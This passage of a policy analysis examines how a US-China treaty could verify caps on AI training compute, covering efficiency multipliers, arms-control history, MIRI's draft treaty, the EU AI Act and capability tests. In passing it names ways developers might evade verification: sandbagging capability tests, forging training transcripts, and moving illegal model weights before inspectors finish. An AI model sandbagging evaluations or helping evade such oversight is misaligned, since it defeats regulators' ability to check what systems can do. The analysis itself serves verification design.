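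Bits measure how much a rival can learn, but not how valuable that knowledge is. A state deciding whether to start a crash programme might need to know only whether its rival's multiplier is above 10, and a single bit is enough to convey that. Old reports can also become more revealing. Daley points out that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems as well as today's.

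### What rivals can work out anyway

Outsiders who know how much physical compute was used to train a public model can estimate its efficiency multiplier by testing it. A declaration would only narrow the range of their estimate.

The information a rival gains from a declared multiplier can also be measured in bits. Suppose the rival knows only that the multiplier is between 1 and 1,000, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. A declaration that it is between 18 and 22 gives the rival about 5 bits. If the rival already knew from testing the public model that it was between 8 and 50, the same declaration would add only about 3 bits.

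This weakens the case for secrecy less than it seems to, because the estimate needs both a figure for physical compute and a model to test. Many developers do not publish their compute figures, which the treaty would oblige them to declare. A developer can also keep its strongest model, the one a rival most wants to know about, for its own research and reveal nothing about it until the treaty requires a declaration.

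### The trade-off between transparency and security

Political scientists have a general explanation for refusals of this kind. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out to explain why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain from an agreement to do less of it.
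2. Fear of secret cheating does not rule out an agreement, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.
3. The monitoring has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating. The more a state could gain by cheating, and the faster it could succeed, the closer the monitoring must be.
4. Closer monitoring can also expose other things, such as weak points in a state's defences, which the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race.
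5. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring is close enough to reassure one side and still safe for the other.

If a state can see enough with its own spies and satellites, it does not need inspections and the fourth step does not matter.

The third step can be written as an inequality. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, an agreement can deter secret cheating only if

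[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

where *S* is the value the agreement creates, *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded, *G* is what the cheat gains from success compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation.

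Suppose *k* is negligible and *G* is twice *S*. If cheating has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitors need at least a 25 per cent chance of catching it. If cheating has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, they need at least a 67 per cent chance. A better training recipe can take effect in a single run lasting a few months, so efficiency would need close monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily detect one. They failed to limit aircraft and armies because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use, and only inspections would have given enough warning. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Physical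 compute resembles the battleship because it requires large installations that draw a lot of power. The multiplier is closer to the aircraft industry, and a state with a low multiplier would have the same reason to refuse an audit that Britain had to oppose inspections.

A state might refuse to open its training records even if its declaration were true, and its rival might take the refusal as proof that it was false. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and could have used what inspectors saw. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and his refusal led to a war.

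The trade-off is worse for efficiency than it was in most of these cases. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be most severe when other secrets lie close to what inspectors have come to see, and in an efficiency audit the recipe being inspected is itself the secret. Copying the recipe would also add directly to a rival's power, whereas learning where a state stores its missiles helps a rival attack them but does not add to the rival's arsenal. If the rival with a multiplier of 8 copied a recipe worth 20, its 100,000 chips would do the work of 250,000 at its old multiplier.

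The harm from a leaked training recipe would also be permanent. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that regrets opening itself to monitoring can close itself again before it rearms. A state whose recipe had leaked could expel the inspectors, but the rival would keep the recipe.

### Objections to the trade-off

The exposure depends on how inspectors work as well as how much they need to find out. In the first negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed only after American officials proposed a narrower system, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Negotiators might find something similar for efficiency. The sealed comparison test is the nearest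 candidate, but it still reveals a result that rivals want.

A trusted third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complied. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge this but add that the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Efficiency secrets also lose value with time, so one option is to delay reporting. If the field improves 3-fold a year, a multiplier from two years ago reveals little about what a developer can do now. But a late report protects the other side less, because a developer that had broken the cap could have been using the illegal model for two years by the time the report arrived.

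Other critics think the argument should start with politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once two adversaries are open to a deal in principle, and that today's adversaries are not. Vaynman's own later book puts more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. On either view, a perfect method of checking multipliers would not bring about a treaty, though an imperfect one might be good enough when political conditions are right.

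Daley argues that better monitoring could leave the parties further from agreement, whereas Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help. In his account, as software gets better at detecting forbidden training runs, it also gets better at extracting secrets from compliance data. The inspected state responds by providing less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying.

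### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of 1963 show how rival states can fail to agree on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

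Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, not a seismological finding. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

Scientists had also shown that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the test left. Opponents of a full ban assumed that a cheating country would succeed at every step, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught.

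Negotiators could leave efficiency out of a treaty, as earlier negotiators left out underground tests. They might agree to count chips and operations, argue over whether a verifier may be wrong about a multiplier by a factor of 1.5 or 3, and then sign a treaty that covers only physical compute. Each side could argue about sandbagging and forged transcripts as the earlier negotiators argued about cavities, since both kinds of cheating are possible and nobody knows how well either would work in practice. Developers would then have a strong reason to focus on efficiency, as the nuclear powers focused on underground tests.

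The later history is a little more encouraging. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which does cover underground tests. Daley recommends similar joint experiments on AI before negotiating positions become fixed, although AI is developing too quickly for them to take twenty years.

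### How Washington and Beijing guard AI technology

The United States and China already treat AI technology as a security asset, though their clearest rules concern chips and software rather than training recipes. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, then withdrew it that May. In 2020 China restricted exports of algorithms that recommend content to individual users.

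American policy has since concentrated on computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is obvious why a government trying to limit a rival's computing power would want to know the rival's multiplier, and why the rival would want to withhold it.

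The US government has also intervened over finished models. It pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported in July 2026 (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

The United States and China both protect the knowledge behind AI models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly in case they revealed confidential information. A government that worries about what its researchers might say abroad is unlikely to let foreign inspectors interview them about their training methods.

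The risk of being accused of distillation may also discourage developers from declaring a multiplier. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If a Chinese developer declared a multiplier of 20, American companies might say that it had achieved this by distilling their models, and the developer would have to reveal more about its data to prove otherwise.

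### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington, the two leaders agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what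 the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the talks for the American side. In November he listed their aims as prompt warnings about serious incidents, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and keeping human judgement in command (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). None of these aims involves checking a limit on training. The exchange on testing comes closest, because two states would need common tests before they could compare models.

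Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also spoke in favour of minimal safeguards but said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

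The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The subjects they had announced before it did not include verification.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even the incident channel would first require both countries to make their own companies report incidents, and that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Before the September talks, Triolo had expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. An efficiency multiplier needs a reference recipe, a set of tests and a rule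 for counting operations, each of which is harder to define than a frontier model.

### Why a state might accept

Cryptography offers some hope that rival states would accept audits. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that two states could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without exposing their secrets. Both sides inspect a program, the program runs on private data, and only the result comes out. Unlike a human inspector, the program retains only what it was written to keep. The non-profit OpenMined has demonstrated the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using private data from more than one organisation.

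Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it against a determined attack by the United States or China would be unwise. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Engineers have begun to build some of the parts. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot system for repeating computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site where another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack verification equipment and publish the results. Amodo would benefit if governments adopted such systems, but the plan to publish failures as well as successes should make the results more useful.

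These methods protect the recipe, but they hide the multiplier only if the program releases a less precise result. For example, the program could take the physical compute as a private input and report only whether the run was within the cap. A rival would then have to estimate the operations from outside, using information such as the number of chips and the length of the run. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, the rival could calculate the highest multiplier consistent with a pass only to within a factor of three.

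States might also accept audits because they fear each other's hidden gains. Suppose two states train under the same limit on physical compute, each with an efficiency multiplier of 20, and each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other has reached 100. Fearing a fivefold disadvantage, both might buy more chips, spy more or prepare to leave the treaty. Exchanging multipliers would show that they were equal and remove the reason for these measures.

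Daley argues that a bargain of this kind is plausible only if both sides expect to keep developing AI, neither believes that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the disadvantages of an emergency response to a surprise outweigh the benefits of hiding. He was describing advance warning of large training runs, which demands less of a state than a cap does. The second condition fails if leaders believe that the first state to build a much more capable system will stay ahead for good.

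The state with the lower multiplier has more to gain from making efficiency auditable, because a cap on effective compute would remove the leader's advantage and the follower would learn from the audits how far behind it is. The leader would therefore want something in return, perhaps access to chips or a limit on another technology in which the follower is strong.

Neither government can be sure whether it would be the leader or the follower. Bessent believes China is many years behind in making chips, according to The Straits Times, but a country short of chips has more reason than its rival to get the most out of each one. While both states are uncertain, each might accept audits as insurance against being the follower. Once they exchanged exact multipliers, one would know it was the leader and have a reason to withdraw. Yes-or-no reports on whether each state was within the cap, with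 physical compute kept private, would make this less likely, because a state could confirm its rival's compliance without learning which of them was ahead.

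## Treaty rules that need no individual declaration

If states will not let anyone check their developers' efficiency multipliers, a treaty could do without declarations. It could assign every developer the same multiplier, cap physical compute without adjusting for efficiency, or require tests of the models. Each of these rules would block some training runs that are within the intended limit or allow some that exceed it.

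Three developers illustrate these errors under a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP. The developer in the running example uses 10²⁶ operations with a true multiplier of 20, so it is at twice the cap. A less efficient developer also uses 10²⁶ operations, but its multiplier is 5, so it is at half the cap. A small, very efficient developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations with a multiplier of 100, so it is also at twice the cap. An ideal rule would allow only the less efficient developer's run.

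### One multiplier for everyone

Under a uniform schedule, the assumed multiplier is 1 when the parties publish the reference recipe and grows by a fixed factor *g* each year. After *t* years, every developer may run

cap / *g*^*t*

physical operations. In effect, this is a physical cap that shrinks every year. The verifier only has to count operations, and rivals learn nothing about anyone's training methods.

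The outcome depends mostly on *g*, the field's yearly gain, and published estimates of *g* vary widely. The table shows the outcome three years after the parties publish the reference recipe.

| Assumed yearly gain | Assumed multiplier | Physical limit (operations) | Running example | Less efficient developer | Small, very efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Wrongly allowed | Allowed | Wrongly allowed |
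| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | Blocked | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | Blocked | Wrongly blocked | Blocked |

No rate gives the right answer for all three. The developer in the running example and the less efficient developer use the same number of operations, so a rule that counts only operations must allow both or block both. The schedule blocks them if the assumed gain exceeds about 2.15-fold a year, because 2.15³ is roughly 10.

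The limits under the two rates differ by a larger factor each year. After five years, a limit that falls 3-fold annually would still permit runs of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but one that falls 10-fold would permit only 10²². Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

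Negotiators could reset the assumed multiplier each year to stop errors from building up. Without resets, if developers improved 5-fold a year and the schedule assumed 3-fold, a typical developer at its limit would reach 4.6 times the intended cap after three years. But to reset the multiplier correctly, the parties would have to know how much efficiency had improved across the field, and the best methods are secret.

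Like a fixed physical cap, a schedule favours the more efficient developer. At the 3-fold rate, the developer in the running example could legally train a model with 7.4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, four times as much as the less efficient developer could.

### A high default that developers can challenge

A treaty could instead assign every developer a deliberately high multiplier, such as 50, and let any developer prove that its own is lower. Without proof, a developer could run up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Proving a multiplier of 20 would raise its limit to 5 × 10²⁵, and proving a multiplier of 5 would raise it to 2 × 10²⁶.

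With declared multipliers, the verifier has to find evidence that a developer has a better recipe than it admits. With a default, the developer has to produce the evidence if it wants to use more computing, and it can decide whether the extra computing is worth what it would reveal. Secrecy reduces permitted operations by a factor of 2.5 for the developer in the running example and by a factor of 10 for the less efficient developer.

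Setting the default too high does less harm than setting it too low, because developers can challenge an overestimate but will say nothing about an underestimate. The small, very efficient developer's 2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as exactly 10²⁷ effective FLOP, so its run would be legal although the true figure is twice the cap. To catch it, the parties would have to set the default at least as high as the best multiplier anywhere, which none of them knows.

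Some developers that could honestly prove a low multiplier would decline to, and so remain wrongly restricted, because a state may not want its rivals to know how inefficient its training is. Silence would still give rivals some evidence about the multiplier. Inefficient developers have the most to gain from a challenge, so rivals would suspect that a developer that never made one was efficient.

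A low multiplier is much harder to prove than a high one. A developer can prove a high one by training a good model with little compute while inspectors watch. But if a recipe does poorly in a paired test, the developer may have nothing better, or it may have withheld its better methods. The developer in the running example could submit last year's recipe, prove a multiplier of 8 and gain permission to run 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. With its current recipe, that run would be 2.5 times the cap.

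The treaty could make the proof easier by applying the lower multiplier to a single training run. The developer would then have to show only that it did not use a better method in that run, rather than that it had no better method at all. A verified training transcript could show this, but it is complete only when training ends, and the developer needs permission before training starts. The verifier could let the run begin under the default limit and extend the limit as parts of the transcript passed inspection.

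### A physical cap that experts revise

Another option is to cap physical compute and have a technical body adjust the cap as methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, works this way. Its limits are much lower than the cap in the running example because it is meant to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities until developers can build it safely.

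| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

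The upper limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. A group of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even at a fairly optimistic speed.

All three developers in the example would be far over the limit. A legal run of 10²⁴ operations could reach 10²⁷ effective FLOP only with a multiplier of 1,000, so the draft would allow almost no runs that a cap of 10²⁷ is meant to prevent. This margin is large enough that the draft can ignore differences between developers. However, the draft would also ban the less efficient developer's run and many much smaller ones.

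The draft would set up a Coalition Technical Body, which would propose changes to these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but only for thirty days. To last longer, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore restore an outdated limit after a month by vetoing the change.

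The technical body could learn when a limit was out of date by testing models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and tracking how capability at a given scale changed. This would let it estimate efficiency across the field without asking any developer for a multiplier, but it would not detect a method that a developer kept out of its declared runs.

The draft does not require developers to declare a multiplier, but it requires them to disclose much more. Before any run above 10²² operations, a developer would have to let the technical body's staff examine all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but the body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received or generated. A state that refused to reveal its multiplier would be very unlikely to let its rival see its training methods. The draft acknowledges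 that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but treats continued competition as the greater danger.

### Restricting efficiency research

Any fixed limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. MIRI warns in its draft that if training efficiency triples each year, a common estimate, inspectors would have to monitor chip clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over what developers could build. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip in less than three years. A major invention could also arrive without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

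MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. States would have to control research that could greatly reduce the computing needed to train general-purpose AI, make AI chips more efficient, or allow training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

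Inspectors could look for violations in several ways. Training runs above 10²² operations would be limited to techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The United States and China could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in selected organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development.

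Small projects would be much harder to find. The draft concedes that some might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In the efficiency studies described earlier, Gundlach and colleagues needed only eight chips for their final experiments, and Patel and Han's largest runs were a thousandth of the size at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Neither project would have needed approval for its training runs. But gains in small experiments do not always carry over to large models, so a secret group might find a promising method without being able to confirm that it worked at scale.

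If intelligence or a whistleblower pointed to a secret project, inspectors could make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence services.

### A threshold that follows the frontier

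The European Union's AI Act already requires regulators to take algorithmic efficiency into account, and developers do not have to declare a multiplier. Developers of models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 51(3), reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary to reflect the state of the art.

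The Commission seems not to have used this power by December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. In late November, the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's online guide to the law, still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

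Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold is unclear. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But in their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ operations so that it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, instead of every model above a fixed level of capability. Regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and a lower threshold would bring in many old ones that probably pose little risk. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by various dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

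Such a threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. The compute used in these runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, so Erben and colleagues calculate that it would have to double roughly every six months. They recommend reviews twice a year, with an expert body monitoring developments between them. They also considered an automatic rule that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. A leading developer could manipulate that rule by choosing when to reveal a large run, and the rule might miss models whose strength came from efficient training.

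In the running example, the developer's 10²⁶ operations are well above the current threshold but would not exceed the higher one. The small, very efficient developer would also stay below the higher threshold, although its model is just as strong. The EU can tolerate such gaps because the Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. Mistakes are also less serious in the EU because the law does not ban models above the threshold. A threshold that always follows the leading 10 to 20 models can help regulators decide which models to examine, but it can't limit how powerful those models become.

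### Adjusting a reporting threshold for efficiency

A regulator could adjust its reporting threshold for efficiency to track a fixed level of capability. It would first estimate the capability of a model trained by standard methods with, say, 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110. Developers would have to report any run above that size and any smaller run that could produce an equally capable model. A developer with a multiplier of 20 would have to report runs above 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

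This would close a loophole, but the regulator would need to predict capability from compute, agree with developers on what counts as a standard method, and revise that baseline as better methods spread. Each extra rule would make the threshold harder to enforce. If the threshold only triggers a duty to report, it may be enough to revise a plain compute threshold periodically so that it covers the strongest current models.

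The adjustment also may not avoid individual declarations, because somebody has to decide which developers have better methods than the baseline. If the developers decide, they are declaring their multipliers in another form. If the regulator applies one estimate to all developers, it has created a uniform schedule.

### Testing the model instead

A capability trigger does not depend on compute. The treaty would specify tests and a threshold score, and any model that reached the score would face a restriction, such as stronger security, a ban on its use or an order to delete it. The EU's law already allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools. MIRI's draft would let the technical body pause a monitored training run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

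In principle, this rule gives the right answer for all three developers. Effective compute equals *R*(*p*), so a cap of 10²⁷ effective FLOP is already a limit on performance. If the treaty used the matching test score directly, the verifier would not need to know how many operations a developer had run or how efficiently it had used them. Negotiators could also choose tests for the abilities that worry them most, such as automating AI research. A single compute figure can't separate these abilities from harmless ones.

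The verifier would still have to measure performance very precisely, and a little sandbagging could hide a model at twice the cap. A model trained specifically for the tests could be wrongly flagged. Results can also go out of date. MIRI's draft points out that someone may discover a new way to prompt an old model that makes it much better at an important task. Inspectors would therefore have to retest old models, whereas the number of operations in a finished training run never changes.

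The greatest loss is the ability to act before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed a compute threshold. An authority could refuse permission based on the planned number of operations, but it cannot get a test score until there is a model to test. MIRI would prefer to limit training by capability, but its draft uses compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

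Once an illegal model exists, its developer can copy the weights to another site before inspectors finish testing, and could then delete the original in front of them. The verifier would then have to monitor how developers run models as well as how they train them, which MIRI expects to require more invasive controls.

Testing a model during training would restore some of the warning. Suppose the developer in the running example trains at a steady pace for ten weeks and its multiplier stays at 20. The run reaches the cap after 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at the end of the fifth week, and each further week adds 20 per cent of the cap. With accurate weekly tests, inspectors could stop the run before it exceeded the cap by more than about 20 per cent.

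Models improve less evenly in real training. Developers often make much smaller adjustments to the parameters near the end of a run, which can quickly improve performance, and post-training later adds further abilities. Inspectors would therefore have to stop the run some way below the cap. To decide how far below, they would need to know how much the remaining steps of the developer's secret training method would add.
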